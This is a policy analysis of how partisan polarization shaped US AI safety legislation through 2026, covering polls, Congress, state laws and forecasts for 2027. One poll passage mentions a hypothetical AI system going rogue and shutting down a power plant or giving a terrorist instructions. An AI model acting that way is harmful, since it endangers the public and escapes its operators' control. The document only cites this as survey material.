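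Politico also asked people to imagine that they were developing AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, reported that 66% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans said they would stop and hope other labs did the same. He concluded that an anti-AI presidential candidate would easily beat a pro-AI one. That conclusion is too strong, because people who would stop if they saw such signs may still doubt that anyone has seen them yet.

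Support for a ban also depends heavily on the alternative. When AIPI asked people to choose between a temporary ban on AI more powerful than existing systems and no regulation, 63% preferred the ban, including 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. When the alternative was mandatory safety measures, support for the ban fell to 21%, and the party gap narrowed from 17 points to 8. About two-thirds of each party preferred the safety measures. Supporters of Sanders's ban on superintelligence could cite the first comparison, and opponents could cite the second.

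### Opinion of AI companies

Between 2024 and 2026, Republicans became more confident that companies would develop AI responsibly, and Democrats became less confident. In Pew's surveys, the gap between the parties grew from one point to 12, although the overall share with little or no confidence was 59% in both years.

The Harris Poll found the same pattern in the annual ranking of 100 highly visible companies' reputations that it publishes with Axios. Axios (2026) reported in May that OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from one point higher in 2024. The gap had also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the previous year.

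These shifts fit the companies' closer relations with Trump better than any change in their safety practices, which would have affected both parties' voters. They also complicate the usual account of partisan coding, because Democrats who distrust OpenAI have a new reason to want rules for it, and Republicans who have warmed to the company have a new reason not to, even if they have never heard of effective altruism.

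Anthropic's scores among Republicans and Democrats were only one point apart, and it ranked 15th overall, compared with 68th for OpenAI. Most people may not have heard about Trump's attack on the company in February, since only 6% of adults told Pew that month that they used Claude. But other AI companies had become more popular with Republicans than with Democrats, so the dispute may have prevented a similar gap for Anthropic by making Republicans like it less. Anthropic first appeared in the ranking in 2026, so there is no earlier score for comparison (Washington Times, 2026).

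### An experiment on candidates and AI

None of these polls can show whether people hold a view because their party does. A direct test would describe the same AI safety rule to everyone, attribute it at random to Trump, to a leading Democrat or to nobody, and compare the answers.

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, ran a related experiment for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes preemption. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, with large samples in Michigan and five Republican states. They randomly assigned each respondent either the Democratic or the Republican candidate in their district, and one position that the candidate might take: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI regulation, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centers. They then took the share of respondents who said the position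 made them more likely to vote for the candidate and subtracted the share who said it made them less likely to.

Trump voters and Harris voters both rewarded candidates who supported liability. Republicans nationally were roughly neutral about candidates who favored preemption or faster permits, but Republican-aligned voters in Michigan and Louisiana were strongly inclined to turn against candidates who supported preemption. Toscano and Stone advised readers to treat what people say about switching their votes with some skepticism. Random assignment makes the comparison between positions more reliable than the estimate of how many votes would actually change.

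The experiment did not test a policy on catastrophic risk. It also measured how taking a position changes what voters think of a candidate, not whether a party label changes what they think of the position. A Republican voter might like a liability law less because a Democrat proposed it, but still think better of that Democrat for proposing it.

In another part of the survey, Toscano and Stone showed people quotations about AI without the speakers' names. They found that 44% agreed with Senator Hawley that AI works against "the working man," and 35% agreed with David Sacks that the country should clear away red tape to help its companies win. If they had shown the names to a random half of the sample, the difference in agreement between the two halves would have measured the effect of the party cue.

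In separate questions about large-scale harm, 69% of voters nationally supported major fines if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant, and 70% if it gave instructions to a terrorist. Voters in the Republican states tended to support such penalties more than the country as a whole. These results don't measure the effect of a party label either, but they make it hard to argue that conservative voters object to holding developers responsible for catastrophes.

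### What members of Congress say about AI

In June 2026, NOTUS published an attempt to classify every member of Congress's views on AI. A journalist there collected members' public statements and proposed bills, and found enough to classify 256 of the 535 representatives and senators.

| Party | Generally positive about AI | Generally critical of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | Nearly 70% | Under 15% |
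| Democrats | Under 15% | Nearly 60% |

She put the rest in a "mixed" category. She usually put members who had sponsored a bill for more safeguards or made skeptical remarks in the critical group, and those who had argued for deregulation to advance AI in the positive group. She acknowledged that this sorting was inherently subjective. Few members support or oppose AI unconditionally, and another journalist reading the same speeches could have grouped the members differently.

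She emailed all the members to ask whether they agreed with their classification. Ten gave interviews and 38 more sent statements. Several Democratic offices objected to the word "critical," and the final count had a dozen fewer Democrats in that category. Representative Dave Min of California, for instance, had warned at a roundtable that the country might "have a revolution on our hands" if it did not deal with AI's challenges. After her email, he sent a statement that also praised AI's "tremendous innovation," and she moved him to "mixed."

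Without those changes, nearly 70% of the Democrats would have counted as critical, about the same as the share of Republicans who counted as positive. The changes may have made the database more accurate or recorded how members wanted to look to donors. NOTUS suggested fundraising as one reason for Democrats' caution. Only one Republican office asked for a change, saying its member was very positive about AI, not mixed. In June, Republicans were evidently more comfortable being seen as the pro-AI party than Democrats were being seen as the party against it.

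The database leaves out more than half of Congress. Members with strong opinions are more likely to make speeches and sponsor bills, so the database probably exaggerates the division among all 535 members. It also predates Trump's hoax post and the November elections.

A member of Congress can support or criticize AI without taking a position on AI safety policy. NOTUS cited Senator Ron Wyden's warning about privacy as an example of criticism and Senator Mike Lee's article on permits for AI infrastructure as an example of support. Readers cannot tell from either statement whether the senator would require tests for biological weapons. Jay Obernolte, whom Toscano and Stone describe as working closely with the industry, sponsored the FRONTIER Act, while Zoe Lofgren, who worried about AI's other harms, opposed SB 1047.

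Votes in Congress have been less partisan than the database, but they don't settle how far members divide by party. NOTUS cited the House's 409–2 vote for the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent, and the Senate's 99–1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws. *Both Parties Agree on AI, Just Not Why* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy Penta Group, added a House committee's 29–0 vote in June for an AI security bill. Penta cautioned that such coalitions could easily break up when the subject moved from disclosure to enforcement, and none of these votes was on a bill like SB 1047.

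### Members compared with voters

AIPI asked voters whether they were more excited about AI's growth or more concerned about its risks, a question that resembles NOTUS's categories. Among Democrats, 61% were more concerned and 14% more excited, compared with 52% and 23% of Republicans. The party gap was nine points on each answer. In the NOTUS database, the gap was about 45 points for critical views and about 55 for positive ones.

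Some of that difference comes from the methods. Voters gave AIPI their opinions in private, while NOTUS inferred members' opinions from public statements. Members also know their party's position better than most voters do. But reclassifying another dozen Democrats would narrow the gap on critical views by only about nine points, so the general finding that Congress is far more divided than the public doesn't depend on a few doubtful cases.

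On safety rules, the gap between Republican and Democratic voters was small. It ranged from zero to about 12 points in AIPI's questions on testing, and reached 14 to 17 points when pollsters asked about pauses or bans. NOTUS's figures can't be used to calculate a comparable gap for Congress. State legislators have voted on safety bills, and the gap between the parties varied. In the California Assembly, the parties were 69 points apart on SB 1047 among members who voted, while most Republicans in New York's Senate supported the RAISE Act.

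## Whether polarization made safety policy harder to pass or keep

By December 2026, most voters in both parties wanted safety rules for advanced AI, but only three states, all controlled by Democrats, had enacted binding ones. Partisan coding could explain this, but each of the seven cases also has a strong rival explanation.

| Case | Who applied the label | How positions split | Outcome | Best rival explanation |
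|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism and FTX | Ted Cruz in 2024, Trump officials in 2026 | Members of both parties took FTX money and questioned safety research | No policy fell because of it | Industry lobbying |
| SB 1047 | Critics, who tied it to effective altruism more than to a party | 87% of Assembly Democrats and 18% of Republicans who voted said yes | A Democratic governor vetoed it | Fears for start-ups and open models |
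| Biden's order | Trump and the 2024 Republican platform | Republican leaders opposed it, but some supported testing | Trump revoked it; the testing institute survived under a new name | Dislike of regulation and of emergency powers |
| State laws and preemption | Trump and an industry super PAC | New York Republicans mostly supported RAISE in the Senate; Republicans in Congress split over preemption | Three state laws stand | Federalism and child safety |
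| Anthropic | David Sacks, Trump and Pete Hegseth | Groups on the left and right backed the company in court | The Pentagon can exclude it, but a court blocked the wider ban | Contract terms and public criticism of the Pentagon |
| Federal proposals in 2026 | Trump, in his "hoax" post | Both parties had sponsors and skeptics | A voluntary order and accord, but no statute | The dispute over preemption |
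| Midterm spending | Populist groups on the left, an industry ally on the right | The two largest networks paid for both parties | New allies from contested races were all Democrats | The Democratic wave |

In two of these cases, Trump or his defense secretary applied the party label and had the power to act on it. They revoked Biden's order and punished Anthropic without needing a vote. In the other cases, the decisive opposition came from an unexpected side, with a Democrat vetoing SB 1047 and Republicans defeating preemption. The label therefore seems to have done the most damage where one official could act alone. But that official was always Trump or someone who worked for him, so the effect of the label can't be separated from that of his own opinions.

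Some of the outcomes were also close. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts that when Marsha Blackburn and Cruz announced their 2025 deal on state AI laws, the newsletter's writer suggested that safety advocates ask why they kept losing every major policy fight. Less than 24 hours later, Blackburn had abandoned the deal and the moratorium had failed. If she had kept to the deal, the table would make partisan coding look more powerful, although public opinion and the parties would have been the same.

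### The Take It Down Act

The same Congress that passed no frontier safety law passed another AI law, the Take It Down Act, almost without dissent. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's notice. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent in February 2025, the House passed it 409–2 in April, and Trump signed it in May.

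Cruz wrote the bill and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar co-led it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk*. The next year, both took part in the Senate negotiations on frontier AI that stalled in September. Because the two senators had already produced a law together on another AI subject, an unwillingness to work across party lines can't explain the stalemate.

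The two efforts differed in several other ways. The Take It Down Act protected identifiable victims from something already happening to them. It required companies to delete certain images, which costs them much less than submitting to government audits or delaying a new model. The president also wanted it, and it wasn't part of a bargain to override state AI laws.

Trump's support may have mattered most. Deseret News (2025) reported that he pushed hard for the bill after Melania Trump made it a focus of her "Be Best" campaign. The year before, House Republican leaders had not brought it to the floor. Republicans controlled the House in both years, so the president's endorsement is a likely reason for the change, although the earlier version may have run out of time. If his endorsement did make the difference, party cues can help AI bills as well as hurt them.

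Neither chamber held a roll-call vote on binding rules for frontier developers, so nobody can count the votes those rules lost by being associated with one party. Leaders may have kept bills off the floor because they expected a partisan fight, but they also did so because the negotiators disagreed about the text.

The state votes offer a partial substitute. In California, the share of voting Assembly Republicans who supported Scott Wiener's bills doubled from SB 1047 to SB 53. Ordinary disagreement over regulation would produce that increase, since Wiener sponsored both bills and SB 53 imposed lighter duties. But most of New York's Republican senators supported a bill stricter than SB 53, so neither party nor strictness alone predicts how a Republican legislator votes on AI safety.

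### How well the rival explanations work

Congress passes few laws on any subject. *Congress and the Politics of Problem Solving* (2013) reported that Congress averaged about 750 laws per two-year term in the 1940s and 1950s and about 450 in the 1990s and 2000s. It also reported that laws had become much longer, with total pages per term rising from around 2,600 to more than 6,000. Fewer and larger bills give sponsors a reason to attach their proposals to must-pass legislation, as Republican leaders tried to do with preemption.

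Technology laws are rarer still. In *House Passes the TAKE IT DOWN Act*, a statement for Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie noted that the act would be the first major law on online content since 2018. A frontier safety bill would probably have failed between 2023 and 2026 even if neither party had associated it with the other. But the rarity of new laws doesn't explain why Trump revoked an order already in effect.

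Industry lobbying explains more of what happened inside the Democratic Party. Wiener and Governor Kathy Hochul both weakened safety bills after companies objected, and neither needed Republican votes. In *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can't Repeat Congress's Tech Governance Failures*, Haven (2026) argued that members of both parties have long given in to the industry's money and to its warnings that regulation would hurt the economy and national security. Haven, who directs the research institute Data & Society and wants much stronger rules, expects companies to court Democrats now that the party has won Congress.

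Technology companies spent large sums on lobbying. According to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*, Meta spent $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia $1.9 million, Anthropic $1.01 million and OpenAI $920,000. Nvidia spent $80,000 in the same quarter of 2024. These totals cover every subject the companies lobbied on, and Anthropic was asking for some of the rules that others opposed. The industry lost the fight over the moratorium, so money did not always decide the result.

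Competition with China gave opponents their most common argument against slowing down. It had a visible effect in May 2026, when Trump postponed his order on testing and then signed a version with a shorter review. The argument is much less persuasive against a rule that only requires a company to publish a safety plan. Representative Lori Trahan considers the argument "debunked." In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), she pointed out that California's SB 53 had been in force since January and that many leading AI companies were still in the state. But SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose what they do, so her evidence can't show how mandatory approval of new models would affect the American lead.

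The president's own preferences explain federal executive policy better than anything else. After the 2024 election, Transformer reported that some of Trump's advisers were very hostile to AI regulation, while others, notably Elon Musk, were very worried about AI and thought governments needed to act. A Republican victory therefore did not settle what would replace Biden's order. Within four months in 2026, Trump ordered voluntary testing, called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, and then signed an accord asking for outside audits. Partisan coding doesn't explain these shifts, because it can't have changed that often in so short a time.

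A president's preferences and his party's cues are hard to separate. Trump may have disliked Biden's order partly because it was Biden's, and other Republicans then followed his lead. The label's influence is easiest to see in the wording of his policies, where he accepted testing for dangerous abilities but avoided the word "safety."

The dispute over what Democrats should get in return for preemption best explains why the most advanced proposals in Congress failed. Once several states had passed laws, that dispute would have arisen even if AI safety had not been associated with either party.

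Without the partisan label, Congress would therefore probably still not have passed a federal AI safety law by December 2026, but parts of Biden's order might have survived, or Anthropic's punishment might have been milder.

### Executive orders and state statutes

Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months. California's SB 53 has survived an attempt in Congress to override state AI laws, a presidential order against them and a Justice Department task force. These two cases suggest but do not establish that statutes last longer than executive orders.

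Comparing the durability of the three states' frontier safety laws with that of Biden's executive order is not entirely fair. The state laws have so far withstood attacks from outside, but none of the three states has had a change of government since enacting them. Trump needed only a signature to end Biden's order, while a Republican governor of California who disliked SB 53 would need a majority in both houses of the Legislature to repeal it, and nobody knows whether legislators would vote for that.

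The people who weakened state AI laws were mostly Democrats. New York Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the RAISE Act in exchange for milder terms, and Colorado's Democratic governor signed a weaker replacement for the state's law on algorithmic discrimination. Federal pressure may have contributed in Colorado, but both laws were weakened without a change in the party in power.

Biden's order was easy to revoke because it was an executive order, and partisan coding made it an attractive target. Trump's June 2026 order and the September accord are also easy to undo, and a Democratic president could cancel the order on taking office in 2029. If that president kept the testing program and changed only its name, as Trump's commerce secretary did with the AI Safety Institute, partisan coding would again have affected the program's name more than its work.

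### When Congress repeals its own laws

In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) challenged the view that federal programs almost never end. They proposed that a program is most likely to be cut, changed or killed when the partisan makeup of the current Congress differs substantially from that of the Congress that created it. According to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, they examined all 2,059 federal programs established between 1971 and 2003 and found that programs changed or ended at a higher rate when control of Congress switched parties.

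Most programs still lasted a long time. According to a summary of the study published by the Niskanen Center, a think tank, each year a program in its first ten years had a 4% to 5% chance of changing or ending, and about a 1% chance of ending. About 15% of programs ended within 20 years. Those that lasted about a decade were much more likely to continue unchanged.

Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws*, studied major repeals from 1877 to 2012. No government publication lists repeals, so they searched old newspapers and reference books for them. They then used survival analysis to estimate how long laws last.

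They found that repeal was most likely when the majority party was ideologically united and had recently come to power after a long time in the minority. The two conditions reinforced each other. When Republicans took both chambers in 1995 after decades as the "permanent minority," a one-standard-deviation increase in their unity roughly tripled the estimated probability of repeal (a 208% increase). For a party that had controlled both chambers for the previous decade, greater unity had no effect.

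Neither party's recent victories much resemble the Republican takeover of Congress in 1995. Republicans had controlled at least one chamber for eight of the ten years before 2025, and Democrats will have done so for six of the ten before January 2027. The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, shows that even a strongly partisan law can last. It passed the Senate 60–39 in 2009 with votes only from the Democratic caucus, and Republicans failed to repeal it in 2017 despite holding Congress and the White House. *Congress in Reverse*, by Ragusa and Birkhead, attributes that failure to divisions among Republicans on the issue. Republicans are also divided on AI.

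These studies provide little direct evidence about AI. Congress has never enacted a frontier safety statute, so it has had none to repeal, and neither study covers executive orders or state laws. Most federal programs also spend money, and the people who receive it will defend them. A safety rule benefits the public by preventing something that may never happen, while its costs fall on a few rich companies that have strong reason to seek its repeal. AI rules can also become obsolete without being repealed. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power than a law's threshold, the law will no longer cover those models.

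### What happened with climate change

Climate change is the usual cautionary example of an issue becoming partisan. Republican voters have become much more skeptical of climate science since the 1990s, and Merkley and Stecula (2020) tried to find out why in *Party Cues in the News*. They used nearly 200 opinion polls to build annual measures of skepticism from 1986 to 2014 and quarterly measures from 2001. They then used software to count the messages from each party's leaders in news coverage, and compared these counts with skepticism over time.

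Messages from party leaders, especially Democrats, were associated with changes in skepticism of climate science, including among Republicans. Big Think, a science website, explained that Democratic messages supporting climate science increased before Republican skepticism rose, and that changes in opinion did not predict changes in the messages. Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment in which they showed about 3,000 Americans recruited online a statement about the scientific consensus, along with a cue from a Republican or a Democrat. The results supported the conclusion that people had learned what to reject from politicians they disliked.

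The usual explanation is a long campaign of misinformation by companies and conservative groups. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, Merkley and Stecula replied that there was relatively little evidence that the campaign had directly reached or influenced the public in a meaningful way. The companies could still be to blame, because they could have influenced politicians and journalists instead.

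Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives who followed the news more closely were more skeptical about climate change, but not about evolution. He concluded that political leaders' rhetoric explained much of their climate skepticism but was unrelated to their beliefs about evolution. Voters apparently follow political leaders more readily on subjects where they have no strong beliefs of their own, and most people have none about frontier AI models.

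AI differs from climate change in ways that should make a backlash slower or weaker. Some of the most prominent people warning about AI are Republicans, so conservatives hear conflicting messages from their own side. Climate policy can raise the price of fuel and electricity for everyone, while the direct costs of a law like SB 53 fall on a handful of companies. In September 2026, 73% of Republican voters still prioritized safety over innovation for AI.

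But that poll came before a Democratic majority in Congress made AI safety part of its program. The climate data cover decades, while few ordinary Republicans had heard Democratic leaders talk regularly about catastrophic AI before September 2026. If Merkley and Stecula are right, the risk of a backlash will grow in 2027 as Democrats talk about the subject more, even if Republican leaders say nothing.

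### Does partisan advocacy backfire?

Many safety advocates have concluded that they should avoid taking sides. They fear that allying with Democrats will lose them the Republican support they need to pass a federal law and keep it. Funders similarly worry that conservatives will distrust any group whose donors also pay for left-wing campaigns.

Other advocates welcome political conflict over AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has urged people who work on AI to make the subject more relevant to movements for economic populism and against "tech oligarchy." The institute is more concerned with workers and concentrated power than with catastrophe, but its approach would still associate AI regulation with one political side.

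*AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, November 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a case for partisan pressure. It argues that a politician who adopts a popular policy looks better, and the policy does not look worse. According to the post, Trump retreated under intense partisan criticism on tariffs and on what it calls the occupation of Minneapolis because his positions were unpopular. Republican attacks on Biden's handling of the border did not make him want looser controls. When Bernie Sanders opposed Flock's surveillance cameras, many right-wing users said they disliked him but agreed with him on the cameras.

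The post also argues that Trump, who will probably be president for two more years, may be the only person who could bring about a pause in frontier development. Persuading him will require much more public attention to AI, and many of the people with the largest audiences are partisans. The post therefore recommends recruiting partisans on both sides rather than handing the issue to Democrats. It also supports funding right-wing groups that work on AI risk, noting that corporations routinely give to both parties without alienating either.

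In all the examples, pressure worked or did no harm. A fair test would also count popular policies that partisans demanded and didn't get. Tariffs raise the prices voters pay, but most voters have not yet felt any harm from a frontier model. Safety rules are popular, but that doesn't show that many people would change their vote over them. The post concedes part of this difficulty, saying it will be exceedingly hard to get Trump to do something he thinks is bad for the stock market.

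The climate research also conflicts with the claim that a popular position doesn't lose support when a partisan adopts it, since Republicans became more skeptical of climate science over time. The two views may be compatible if they apply to different periods. Pressure can move a president within months, while a backlash among his voters may take years. An advocate who thinks the next two years will decide everything could reasonably accept the risk of a backlash, but one who wants a law to survive several changes of government should worry about it more.

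Safety advocates probably could not have avoided the partisan label by staying silent. Opponents applied it in most of the seven cases, often citing things that had little to do with what advocates were saying about AI. Trump attacked Biden's order over censorship, and Hegseth invoked effective altruism in a dispute about military contracts. Anthropic had publicized its work with the administration, but Trump still called it a left-wing company. In Utah, the Republican White House opposed a safety bill even though its sponsor was a Republican.

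Advocates would also have lost something by staying silent. Without Wiener's campaign for SB 1047, there might have been no SB 53, and New York would have had no California law to copy. But some choices made the partisan label easier to apply. Biden put his reporting rules in the same executive order as his policies on equity, and Trump would have found them harder to attack in a separate order. Kamala Harris told an international audience that AI safety included bias and disinformation. Idaho legislators won unanimous support for their bill after they stopped talking about bias and started talking about openness, so advocates may gain more from choosing their words and allies carefully than from saying nothing.

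### The votes in 2027

Democrats will have 56 senators in their caucus and at least 260 House members. The House total could still rise, because Louisiana will hold two runoffs on December 12 (Skinner 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*). The table assumes that every member votes and no Democrat defects.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republicans needed | Share of that chamber's Republicans |
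|---|---|---|---|---|
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 | 9% |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 | 25% |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 to 262 | 28 to 30 | 16% to 17% |

Each Democrat who votes no adds one to the number of Republicans required. Absences make an override easier, since it takes two-thirds of those voting, but they don't reduce the 60 votes needed to end debate.

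State votes give a rough idea of how hard these numbers would be to reach. About 12% of all California Assembly Republicans voted for SB 1047 and 20% for SB 53, while at least 77% of Republicans in New York's Senate voted for RAISE. If Republicans in Congress supported a bill at even the SB 1047 rate, they would supply enough votes to end a Senate debate, but only New York's rate would be enough to override a veto in both chambers. An override would also require Republicans to vote against a president of their own party, which none of those state legislators had to do.

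Winning eleven Republican senators may not be much harder than winning four. In *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* (Stevenson, 2026), Sarah Binder, a political scientist who studies the filibuster, said a bill moderate enough to win four Republicans might attract a dozen or more, because few senators are near the ideological center. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute said coalitions large enough to override Trump no longer looked inconceivable, particularly on bills that return power from the president to Congress. But an AI safety bill would more likely give power to an executive agency, and some Republicans who supported it would probably refuse to help override Trump's veto.

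### Opposing forecasts

*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), published the day after the election, predicted that Congress would pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027. Hashim expected the bill to include tough safety standards, mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, and narrower preemption, because Democrats would have less need to compromise, defeated Republicans would be more willing to oppose Trump, and members would fear the industry's super PACs less. He also thought Trump might sign it, because Trump hates losing and could replace the advisers he blamed, and because AI companies preparing for a Democratic president in 2028 would soften their opposition.

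Londono, writing for the Cato Institute, argued that if a bill must avoid a veto from an administration that wants light regulation, the result should be light rules that address the main concerns. In *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, Revell (2026) expected closer scrutiny of data centers but also emphasized that Trump would keep his veto.

The two forecasts differ mainly over what Trump would sign. Hashim is probably right that four Republican senators will be easier to win over to a bill than before, since several were already working on safety bills in 2026. His claim about the super PACs is weaker, because candidates' party predicted the November results much better than their backers' AI policy did. Because Londono's argument doesn't depend on a change in Trump's character or staff, a bill on safety plans, incident reports and perhaps outside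 audits looks more likely than one requiring government approval of new models. But Trump's positions on AI changed so often in 2026 that neither forecast deserves much confidence.

Democrats may not choose the bill most likely to become law. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reported plans for many bills on AI systems and data centers. These bills will compete for time with a first-100-days agenda focused on the cost of living and investigations of Trump, according to ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). Wallach expects Democrats to pass some popular bills knowing that Trump will veto them, to show voters what the party would do after 2028. A vetoed AI safety bill could help Democrats in the 2028 election and make safety look more like a Democratic cause.

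Trahan's update to the FRONTIER Act would make the bill stricter by placing independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies, requiring reports of near misses, and letting the government order a developer to fix or pause a model that posed a catastrophic risk. Cruz and John Thune discussed a similar power to block unsafe models while Republicans controlled the Senate. If they oppose Trahan's version in 2027, they may have reasons other than partisan coding, such as a broader definition of risk or weaker preemption. The original FRONTIER Act would be a clearer test, because its text is public and several House Republicans signed on to it. If those Republicans voted against the same text under a Democratic majority, partisan coding would be the most likely explanation.
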